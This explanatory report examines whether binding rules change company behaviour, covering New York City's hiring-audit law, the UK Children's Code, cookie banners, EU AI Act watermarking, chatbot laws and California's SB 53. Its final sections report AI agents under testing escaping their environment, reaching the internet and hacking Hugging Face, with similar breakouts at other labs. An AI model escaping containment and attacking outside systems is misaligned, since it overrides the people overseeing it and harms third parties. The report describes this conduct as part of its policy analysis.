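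The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses, and the search took place only months after enforcement began. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found more audits in a longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and ended up with 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

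### What the published ratios leave out

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The tools may really produce so few low ratios, but people in the audit industry said in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with low ratios for two groups before the students started searching, although it may have stopped using the tool.

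An employer with a bad audit result has good reason not to publish it, because federal regulators and any rejected applicant who sues could use a published ratio of 0.67 as evidence. A discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. The earlier deterrence calculation assumed that a company's only cost of complying is the cost of taking care, but here complying can also lead to a lawsuit.

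Wright and colleagues found that 2.3% of ratios (nine in 386) fell below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits they collected had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because Wright and colleagues counted single ratios and Gerchick and colleagues counted audits. The 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues studied contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about half of all reports of that length would include at least one. An employer or a critic can therefore cite whichever figure suits their case.

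Missing data make both figures doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that, in the first example, another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 30 out of 200, or 15%, and the ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.5. If it selected all 50, the women's rate would be 40%, higher than the men's. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though they accept that such an extreme case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

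Auditors are allowed to use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function rather than the hiring software. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so that audit would probably have shown little bias however biased the software was.

### What auditors said about the work

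Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 for *Auditing Work*. Most liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. Those who had followed the drafting blamed lobbying by software vendors and large employers for narrowing the definition of a covered tool. The public comments on the draft rules fit that account, because the "substantially assist" test stayed after industry asked to keep it and civil society groups asked to delete it.

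The interviewees disagreed about an auditor's role. Some only calculated the ratios, while others also advised clients on fixing problems, which a few considered incompatible with independence. The law bars auditors with a financial stake in the outcome, but sets no qualifications and creates no body to supervise them. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the independent auditor. The rules did little to prevent conflicts of interest, which have also damaged audits in other industries.

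Auditors often found it harder to get data than to analyse it. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor usually holds the records, and some vendors cited trade secrets or confidentiality agreements as reasons not to share them. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. The same auditor said that the city's guidance on choosing data was so loose that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women because women make up about half the country's population.

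Still, some interviewees thought the audits had done some good. They described clients who at first insisted that the auditor must have the wrong data but later accepted that their tool had a problem. Some clients went on to buy wider help with data management or ethics training. These interviewees sell those services, so they have a reason to be optimistic, but they also saw work that was never published online.

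### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, DLA Piper reports, including problems with the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and where the company had posted the results. One company can account for several breaches, so fewer than 17 companies may have been involved.

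The department had drawn its 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a rights group whose staff also worked on *Auditing the Audits*. All the companies had published something. The review therefore shows how carefully officials read the audits they had, but not how many employers should have published one and didn't.

For those employers, the department relied on complaints and received few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's helpline, about hiring software, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer.

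The department's head had told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first". But the city's technology office had offered technical help, and the Comptroller found that the department hadn't consulted it when deciding whether companies had broken the law. Officials also hadn't used their own enforcement workbook. The department could therefore have avoided some of the failure on its existing budget.

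### What the city has done since

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, checks on whether employers repeat their audits every year, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding unreported breaches, or to commit to investigating all the potential breaches the Comptroller had found. This account comes from Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a consultancy that carries out these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

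The refusals left the main weakness in place, but Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, says the department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

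This could make Local Law 144 a much more serious threat, but the change is recent. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt still described enforcement as quiet in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, but advised employers not to assume they were safe.

### Whether the tools changed

No study has yet shown that a hiring tool became less biased because of Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues came closest, comparing 13 pairs of audit reports from 2023 and 2024. Most of the reports didn't give a version number or otherwise show whether the vendor had changed the software. Some of the second reports reused data from the first report's period, while others used newer data or a mixture. A higher ratio in 2024 might therefore mean a fairer tool, different applicants or a different choice of records.

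There is slightly better evidence that employers changed how they use the tools. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York but kept them elsewhere. This change may not have helped applicants. The employer presumably went back to human reviewers, who may be more or less biased than the tools, and whose decisions the law doesn't require anyone to audit.

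The better way to test whether the law changed hiring software would be to run one fixed set of fictional applications through each version of a tool since 2021. Researchers would need the old versions, which only the vendors have. Comparing New York with other cities wouldn't answer the question, because vendors sell the same software across the country. If a vendor improved its product to please New York customers, applicants in Chicago would benefit too, and the comparison would show no difference.

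### Binding rules in general and this law in particular

New York's experience suggests that legal force is not enough by itself, since researchers could find only a few dozen published reports from the first 16 months of a law with daily fines. It doesn't prove that binding AI rules fail, because it is much weaker evidence of what employers would do if they expected an inspector to catch them. It also doesn't show that a voluntary code would have worked better, because no comparable city tried one. The law probably achieved some formal compliance, since the reports that did appear cite it.

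Much of the failure came from drafting choices that another binding law could avoid. The most damaging was to let employers decide whether the law covered them. Wright and colleagues would define covered tools by their purpose, so that any system that scores or ranks applicants would count, however much weight the employer gives it. A missing audit would then be much stronger evidence of a breach. The change would also remove a possibly useful incentive, because employers can now escape the law by relying less on the software.

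Relying on complaints was a separate mistake, because applicants rarely know that software has ranked them, and those who never receive a notice have little reason to suspect they were owed one. Officials can therefore infer almost nothing about the number of breaches from the small number of complaints. Several of these researchers recommend a public register, which would help. If employers also had to file a statement when they used no covered tool, inspectors could check those statements.

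The city put the duties on employers partly because it has little power over vendors based elsewhere. But an employer that leases hiring software usually can't retrain it, and can only complain, switch products or stop using such software. Even perfect enforcement would have affected developers only through their customers. A state or national law could make vendors responsible for the audits. One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues wanted vendors to publish the results for every employer that uses their tools.

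The audit rule was also harder to check than it looks. Two competent testers should get the same answer, but the city found one problem where the Comptroller found at least 17. Careless reviewing explains some of that gap, but auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. The rules require them to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of audits.

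None of these repairs would require an employer to abandon a tool with a ratio of 0.67. That would require a minimum ratio or a ban on discriminatory results. Illinois has had such a ban since January 2026. Cunningham and Witt explain that an employer there commits a civil rights violation by using AI that has the effect of discriminating, though the state doesn't require an audit that would reveal the discrimination. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, doesn't require audits either, but it gives employers a reason to test their software by letting courts consider anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. New York's law, by contrast, discourages employers who fear a bad result from publishing one.

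## Laws that prescribe features of the product

Local Law 144 specified what employers had to measure and publish, but set no requirements for the hiring software itself. A few other laws prescribe what the product must do, which is closest to what critics of voluntary guidelines want. The older ones come from privacy law, where researchers have had years to check whether companies complied.

### Default settings for children

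The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, covers online services that children are likely to use, and took full effect in September 2021. Privacy settings must be high by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different setting. Features that rely on profiling, which means predicting a person's interests from their data, must generally be off by default. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, issued the Code and can fine companies that break the data protection law behind it.

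Outsiders can easily check many of these requirements. For example, a tester can open an account with a 14-year-old's date of birth and see whether strangers can read its posts.

*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) counted 128 changes to children's privacy and safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced publicly between 2017 and early 2024. The largest number in any year was 42, in 2021. Of the 128 changes, 63 were to defaults. Only 12 of these came before 2021, while 25 came in 2021, including 21 in the summer or early autumn, around the Code's deadline. In July, for example, Instagram began making new accounts private by default for everyone under 16, or under 18 in some countries.

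If companies had spread the 25 changes evenly over the year, about ten would have fallen in the five months of summer and early autumn, rather than 21. The cluster is unlikely to be chance, although companies often announce several changes together, so the 21 may come from a handful of decisions. The type of change is also consistent with the Code having caused them. Before 2021 the companies mostly added tools that users had to find and switch on, and then they turned to changing default settings, as the Code requires. General public worry about children online would more likely have led to more changes of both kinds.

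There are also reasons to doubt that the Code caused these changes. Only five announcements mentioned any law, and none of those five mentioned the Code, though Wood suggests that companies avoid crediting laws because doing so could encourage more of them. Snap's changes peaked in 2023, two years later than the Code's timing would suggest. American politicians were pressing Instagram over teenagers' mental health in 2021, which could have led Meta to make changes without any British rule. Companies often didn't say which countries a change covered, so it is hard to compare British children's accounts with those elsewhere.

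The Code probably caused many of the changes to default settings in 2021, but the evidence that it caused the rest is weaker. *UK Age Appropriate Design Code Assessment* (2024) goes further, crediting the Code with 91 changes across six products. Wood, who did the research, is a former deputy commissioner at the ICO. He did it for a centre that the London School of Economics runs with 5Rights Foundation, whose chair campaigned for the Code. Both Wood and the centre had some reason to hope the Code had worked, though readers can check the public dates of the announcements.

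### From defaults to parental controls

Wood's follow-up found 108 changes on 70 platforms from 2024 to 2026. According to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026), the four large companies had moved from protective defaults to tools such as parental controls. Unlike defaults, parental controls protect a child only if the parents find and use them. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suspects that the companies now prefer measures that are easy to announce and hard to verify.

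Protection may have weakened, but a count of changes can't establish that. If a company made teenagers' accounts private by default in 2021 and added parental controls in 2025, the count would show a shift from defaults to tools even though the default is still there, because it includes each change only in the year it was made. To measure protection, researchers would need to record which settings a new child account has each year.

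Age checks have also spread quickly. The follow-up found at least one method on 46 of the 70 platforms, and many companies named Britain's Online Safety Act as the reason. But Posos Devrani cites a survey by the charity Internet Matters in which almost half of children thought the checks were easy to get around, and about a third said they had done it. 5Rights Foundation reports that seven in ten children aged 11 to 17 still come across harmful content, the same share as before the Act's child safety duties began in July 2025. That figure concerns the Act rather than the Code, and private accounts were never meant to remove harmful videos. But it does show that products can change visibly without fewer children coming across harmful content.

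### The reject button

Cookie banners had a much slower start. Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, and advertisers use many of them to follow people from site to site. EU law requires consent for cookies that a site doesn't strictly need, and the General Data Protection Regulation raised the standard for consent in 2018. Most regulators say that refusing cookies has to be as easy as accepting them.

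Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested how many sites met that standard in September 2019. They searched the UK's 10,000 most popular websites for the five most common products for running consent banners, and could analyse 680 sites. To meet the minimum conditions, a site had to ask for consent through a clear action such as a click, make rejecting everything take no more clicks than accepting everything, and leave all optional boxes unticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three conditions. Half had no button for rejecting everything, and about a third treated actions such as scrolling or simply visiting the page as consent.

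Most sites ignored the requirement, even though anyone could have counted those clicks and the possible fines were huge. A second experiment suggests why. Nouwens and colleagues showed banners to 40 people in the United States during their normal browsing. Removing the reject button from the first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small and mostly students, but the effect is large. Websites can earn more from visitors they can track, so a fair banner costs them money. The experiment also shows that the button serves its purpose, because people choose differently when they have it.

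### What moved the websites

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to reconstruct old banners. Among 2,479 European sites that had a banner throughout the period, the share offering a way to reject cookies rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% in September 2024.

France shows most clearly what guidance and penalties each did. Its regulator, the CNIL, published recommendations in January 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to follow them. Compliance did not jump after either date. On 31 December 2021 the CNIL fined Google and Facebook a total of €210 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, and threatened a further €100,000 a day if they didn't fix this within three months. By March 2022, 16% more French sites were compliant, and another 22% were by September. Most of these sites had not been fined,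 so they were probably reacting to the fines on Google and Facebook. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) cites other research in which the share of banners with both accept and reject buttons on the first page rose from 15% to 48% between 2021 and 2022, and also gives the French fines as the likely cause.

Across countries, however, Dimova and colleagues found that the share of banners with a reject option correlated more strongly with whether the national regulator had published guidance (0.62) than with how many cookie cases it had handled (0.42). This gives some support to the view that companies mainly need to know what to do. But the comparison covers only 23 countries, too few to be confident which correlation is really stronger, and it counts a reprimand and a €150 million fine as one case each. Slovakia reached 43% with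 no recorded cases or guidance, perhaps because its websites copied changes made elsewhere. I give the French sequence more weight because it follows the same sites before and after each event, though one of the researchers works for the CNIL.

Enforcement sometimes worked without a fine. In May 2021 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, began a campaign of complaints against 500 websites that used the consent tool OneTrust, and 42% of them had fixed their problems by August. The British regulator later tested the country's 1,000 most popular websites. ICO (2025) reports that 415 passed unaided, another 564 passed after the regulator contacted them, and 21 were still failing in December 2025. The regulator sent letters first, opened investigations where those failed, and issued preliminary enforcement notices in only 17 cases.

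Those tests were stricter than counting buttons, because the ICO also checked whether a site stored advertising cookies before visitors had chosen or after they had refused. A site can formally comply with the duty to offer a choice and then ignore what the visitor chose. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) examined 97,000 websites popular in the EU and found that 65.4% of those with a reject option probably collected data from people who had used it.

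Cookie banners are much worse outside the group that the ICO tested. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) examined sites on a worldwide popularity list, visiting them from the UK in May 2026. Of the 1,058 notices it found, a third offered no direct way to reject cookies and another 17% made the reject option less prominent.

| Date | Sites | What counted as passing | Share |
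|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 680 popular UK sites with common consent tools (Nouwens and colleagues) | Three minimum conditions | 12% |
| September 2024 | 2,479 European sites with long-standing banners (Dimova and colleagues) | Any way to reject | 31% |
| December 2025 | The UK's top 1,000 (ICO) | Three tests, including what the cookies did | 98% |
| May 2026 | 1,058 notices on a worldwide list (Clarke and Mehrnezhad) | A direct and equally prominent way to reject | About 50% |

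The rows use different samples and tests, so they don't form a trend. The simplest explanation for the striking gap between the last two is that the ICO wrote to one group of websites but not to most of the other group.

### Article 50 of the AI Act

Rules of this kind for AI are much newer. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and its main duties are these:

- A chatbot or other interactive system must tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.
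- Anyone who uses AI professionally to produce a deepfake, meaning realistic but false images, audio or video of existing people, places or events, must disclose that it is artificial. A similar duty covers some AI-written text on matters of public interest.
- Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output so that software can detect it as artificial.

Companies whose systems were already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for missing marks as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the Act caps the fine at whichever amount is lower. The maximum therefore rises with turnover for the largest companies, but it does little to deter a start-up with hardly any revenue, as in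 the earlier deterrence example. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share the work of enforcement.

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, published in June 2026. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and prove it in some other way, and they can expect more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. The Commission says enforcement for companies that sign will focus on whether they follow the code.

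Unlike the White House commitments of 2023, this voluntary code is tied to a law. Companies sign it because the law will apply to them anyway and the code is the easiest way to comply. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence that companies will accept a code without legal backing.

The duties also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. A tester can open a chatbot and see whether it says it is an AI. But the Act requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, and two competent testers could disagree about whether a mark is robust if it survives cropping but not a screenshot.

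### Marks on images before the law applied

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, provide a baseline from before the duties began. They asked each of 50 widely used image generators for at least two pictures, including one of a PhD student and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the companies' documentation and searched the images for marks.

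Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) used some machine-readable mark. Eight of the ten systems offered directly to the public by the company that built the model had one, compared with 11 of the other 40. The most common method was a note in the image's metadata, the descriptive information stored in the file, which anyone can delete and social media sites often remove automatically. Only eight systems had an invisible watermark in the picture itself.

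Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems added one, but five of those let the user remove it, for instance by paying for a subscription, so 8% of systems had a label that always appeared. Companies had less reason to resist invisible marks, because customers who want a clean picture don't notice them. Several of the companies that used machine-readable marks also run search engines or social platforms, and may want to recognise artificial images for their own purposes.

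The smaller apps may be the hardest to change. Many use another company's model, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the original developer's watermark often didn't carry over to the app. Article 50 puts the duty on whoever provides the finished system, so an authority may have to pursue hundreds of app makers, even though changing a few models would reach most of them. Among providers outside the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the researchers recorded locations for 40, and only three were in the EU.

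Rijsbosch and colleagues published their detection tool, so other researchers can repeat the count. Until this week, a repeat would have shown little about compliance by older systems, which were still in their grace period. The staggered dates allow a useful comparison, because between August and December a system launched in late August had to mark its images, while one launched in July didn't. If the newer systems marked far more of their output in those months, the legal duty would be a likely reason, provided that companies reluctant to mark images hadn't rushed their products out in July.

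### Watermarks in text

Text is harder to mark than a picture because it has less room to hide a mark. In one well-known method, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but software with the key can count the favoured words. Ordinary writing would contain about 100 of them in every 200 words. If a 200-word text has 130, the odds of that happening by chance are below one in 50,000. For a 20-word message with the same proportion, 13 favoured words, the odds are about one in eight, so the count can't show whether the message was marked.

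Short texts are therefore a problem. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the experts who led work on the code set a length threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, after discussing it with the major companies. Uuk also reports that Anthropic will watermark text from future Claude models to comply with the Act, as several competitors are doing. When Guldimann and colleagues tested twelve language models in 2024, none had a built-in watermark. Two years later, several leading companies are moving to watermarking and give the law as their reason. This is stronger evidence that a law caused the change than Wood could find for the Children's Code.

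It is less certain that the marks will help anyone. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a provider can comply in full while a person who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The image has to reach a platform that checks for the mark and shows a label. Platforms may hesitate to do this because, according to one researcher cited by Uuk, engagement drops significantly when people know that something is AI-generated. Shared technology could make detection easier. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, says Google has been working with OpenAI, Nvidia, Apple and others on tools for showing where content came from, including Google's own watermark, SynthID.

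### Companion chatbots

Two American states prescribe features for companion chatbots, AI systems that people use as a friend or partner. New York's law took effect in November 2025. The chatbot must tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. Its operator must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for breaches.

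California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires chatbot operators to have a suicide-prevention procedure and publish it. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

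The reminders are very easy to check, since a tester needs only an account and a few hours. The suicide procedures are much harder to check. A chatbot might give a helpline number to someone who states a plan outright but miss someone who only hints at one, and a company could tune its detector to the phrases it expects testers to try. California will require yearly reports on the number of crisis referrals from July 2027, but a high number could mean careful detection or unusually distressed users. The duties towards minors depend on the operator knowing the user's age, so an operator that avoids finding out may have fewer duties, much as employers in New York City could decide that the audit law didn't cover them.

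The effect of these laws on chatbots is hard to determine. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company and before either law took effect. Posos Devrani says Wood's follow-up couldn't establish what drove AI companies' recent safety changes but suggested that both the lawsuits and the state laws may have contributed. A test of compliance would have to run the same scripted conversations on many chatbots, with adult and child accounts, and repeat them after each update.

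### Why some features changed quickly

Private accounts for teenagers, buttons to reject cookies on Britain's biggest websites and watermarks in text all spread within a year or two of a deadline or a credible threat. Private accounts and reject buttons are easy to see and test. The ICO could check 1,000 websites and then recheck them, and site owners who got its letter knew exactly what it would check next time. Fixing a banner also takes little engineering, so a company that expected to lose a dispute with the ICO had no reason to prolong it.

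Companies are also more likely to comply if their competitors have to make the same change. A news site that is the only one to add a reject button loses advertising income to its rivals, which is the dilemma in the earlier table of profits. When a regulator tests all of the top 1,000 sites at once, the site is at much less of a disadvantage. Similarly, some of Anthropic's critics said watermarking would make Claude's writing worse, but customers who switch to another company that follows the code will get watermarked text there too. They can still switch to a company that ignores the law, and the advantage of doing so grows as the large companies comply.

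In 2019 it was already easy to see and test whether a website had a reject button, but that wasn't enough by itself, and nearly nine in ten of the sites that Nouwens and colleagues tested failed. Later, regulators and noyb began looking at particular websites and telling their owners what would happen next.

Recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or posts a child sees next, changed later than default settings. Wood dates most of those changes to 2022 and 2023. Newer laws that deal directly with recommendations arrived around then, which may fully explain the delay. But recommenders are also much harder to inspect than privacy settings. Researchers have had to create fake child accounts, search and "like" things as a child might, and watch what the system sends them. The company can then change the system the following week.

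## Laws that hold frontier AI companies to their own safety rules

Lawmakers could require a reject button because everyone knows what one is. They have nothing as definite to require for frontier AI, because no agreed test shows that a model is safe to release, and many of the people who best understand the existing tests work for the companies that build the models. California and the EU have therefore adopted forms of enforced self-regulation, which leave the detailed rules to the companies.

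### The argument for letting companies write the rules

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the best-known proposal for holding companies to their own rules in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each company writes rules for its own circumstances, and the regulator either approves them or sends them back as too weak. The company also sets up its own inspection team, which has to tell the regulator if managers overrule it. The regulator's officials mainly check that the team is competent and independent. Breaking one of the rules is an offence even though the company wrote it.

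A company that writes its own safety rules can fit them closely to its work and propose changes as soon as its technology changes. Inspectors employed by the company know where to look for problems. Managers also find it harder to dismiss a rule as unworkable if they proposed it themselves.

Frontier AI also meets Coglianese and Lazer's test for this approach, because the results of safety work are hard to monitor. An inspector can test meat for bacteria, but nobody can judge a safety programme by counting the biological weapons a model has helped to build, because the aim is to keep that number at zero.

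*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, argues that making companies disclose their safety practices, and the evidence behind them, gives legislators something to base the next law on. Without that evidence, a government that acts early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Companies design the practices because they hold much of the expertise, and public bodies verify what the companies claim. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

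This argument depends on officials being able to check the companies' claims. If they can't, the next law will be based on whatever the companies chose to say about themselves.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must:

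- write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally;
- publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of the risk assessments they carried out under the framework;
- report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. It also protects employees who report dangers. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is.

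The duty to follow the framework gives the company's own wording legal force. Suppose one company promises to test its models for hacking ability every month and another promises to do so "regularly". If both test twice a year, only the first has clearly broken the law. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* lists topics that a framework must cover, but it doesn't set a maximum level of risk or specify what a company must do when a model exceeds its limits.

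Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and required companies to report some kinds of incident only if they cause harm. They excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also kept risk assessments for internally used models from the public. Companies send the state confidential summaries of them.

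Earlier, stricter proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, according to *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Without compulsory audits, California has to verify companies' claims mainly through the documents they file, tips from employees and the Attorney General's general powers of investigation.

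New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which also rely on published frameworks and incident reports. New York's law, as the governor signed it in December 2025, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Even a $3 million fine is small for a company of this size. None of the three states decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

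### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The first serious dispute over a company's own rules concerns OpenAI. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describe the Frontier Governance Framework that the company published in May 2026. It promised to assess each new model in four categories:

- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
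- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

In each category OpenAI would assign the model a risk tier from one to three, and each tier committed the company to particular safeguards.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The accompanying documents contained no tiers. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied.

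OpenAI did publish risk evaluations for these models, but under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" under that policy, the highest cyber rating, so it was not hiding the model's hacking ability. It told Nolan and Forlini that the framework remained the foundation of its safety work, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements.

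This defence is reasonable for cyber offence, where the two documents overlap, but much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. If OpenAI assigned all the tiers privately, it could have kept its promise to assess the models. But SB 53 separately requires companies to publish a summary of the assessments they make under their frameworks, and an outsider looking for the loss-of-control tier would not have found one.

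The tier determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply, so without it nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra had the promised safeguards. But the omission doesn't prove that any safeguard was missing.

If a court found against OpenAI and counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. That is too little to influence the launch of a leading model, though a finding that OpenAI had broken a safety law would somewhat reduce trust in the company.

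The dispute does support one part of the case for this kind of law. The Midas Project, a small non-profit with no inside access, found the discrepancy by comparing OpenAI's framework with the documents the company published at each launch. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan and Forlini that under SB 53 "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but that a company then has to follow them. If the policy had been voluntary, outsiders could have made the same comparison, but OpenAI would have risked only embarrassment.

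### An attack that the law didn't cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, says the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. It says OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company, days later.

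An attack like this is close to what frontier AI laws are meant to prevent, but the state said it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

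Under SB 53, if a model breaks out of a company's test environment and attacks another business, the company has violated the law only if it also broke one of its own rules or failed to report an incident the law required it to report. American meat regulation handles safety failures better, because a plant can violate the rules just by letting contaminated food leave.

OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models in training or evaluation and to make companies monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its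 confidential information.

The request matches the earlier example of two companies that would both earn more if a law required both to take care. After July, OpenAI was going to spend more on containment whatever the law required, and an amendment would make its competitors spend more too. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in looking cooperative. These motives don't make the amendment a bad idea, but a narrow definition might not cover a model that escaped and used a stranger's computers without exposing anything confidential.

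### The investigation and the lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The investigation was separate from the Midas Project's complaint about risk tiers. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions the attack, related incidents, and general monitoring of whether AI companies comply with state law.

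On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay civil penalties (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

The state's first main accusation is that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. The second is that OpenAI misled the public by describing its test environments as secure and closely monitored while failing to follow its own internal policies. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as replying that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.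 No court has tested either side's account.

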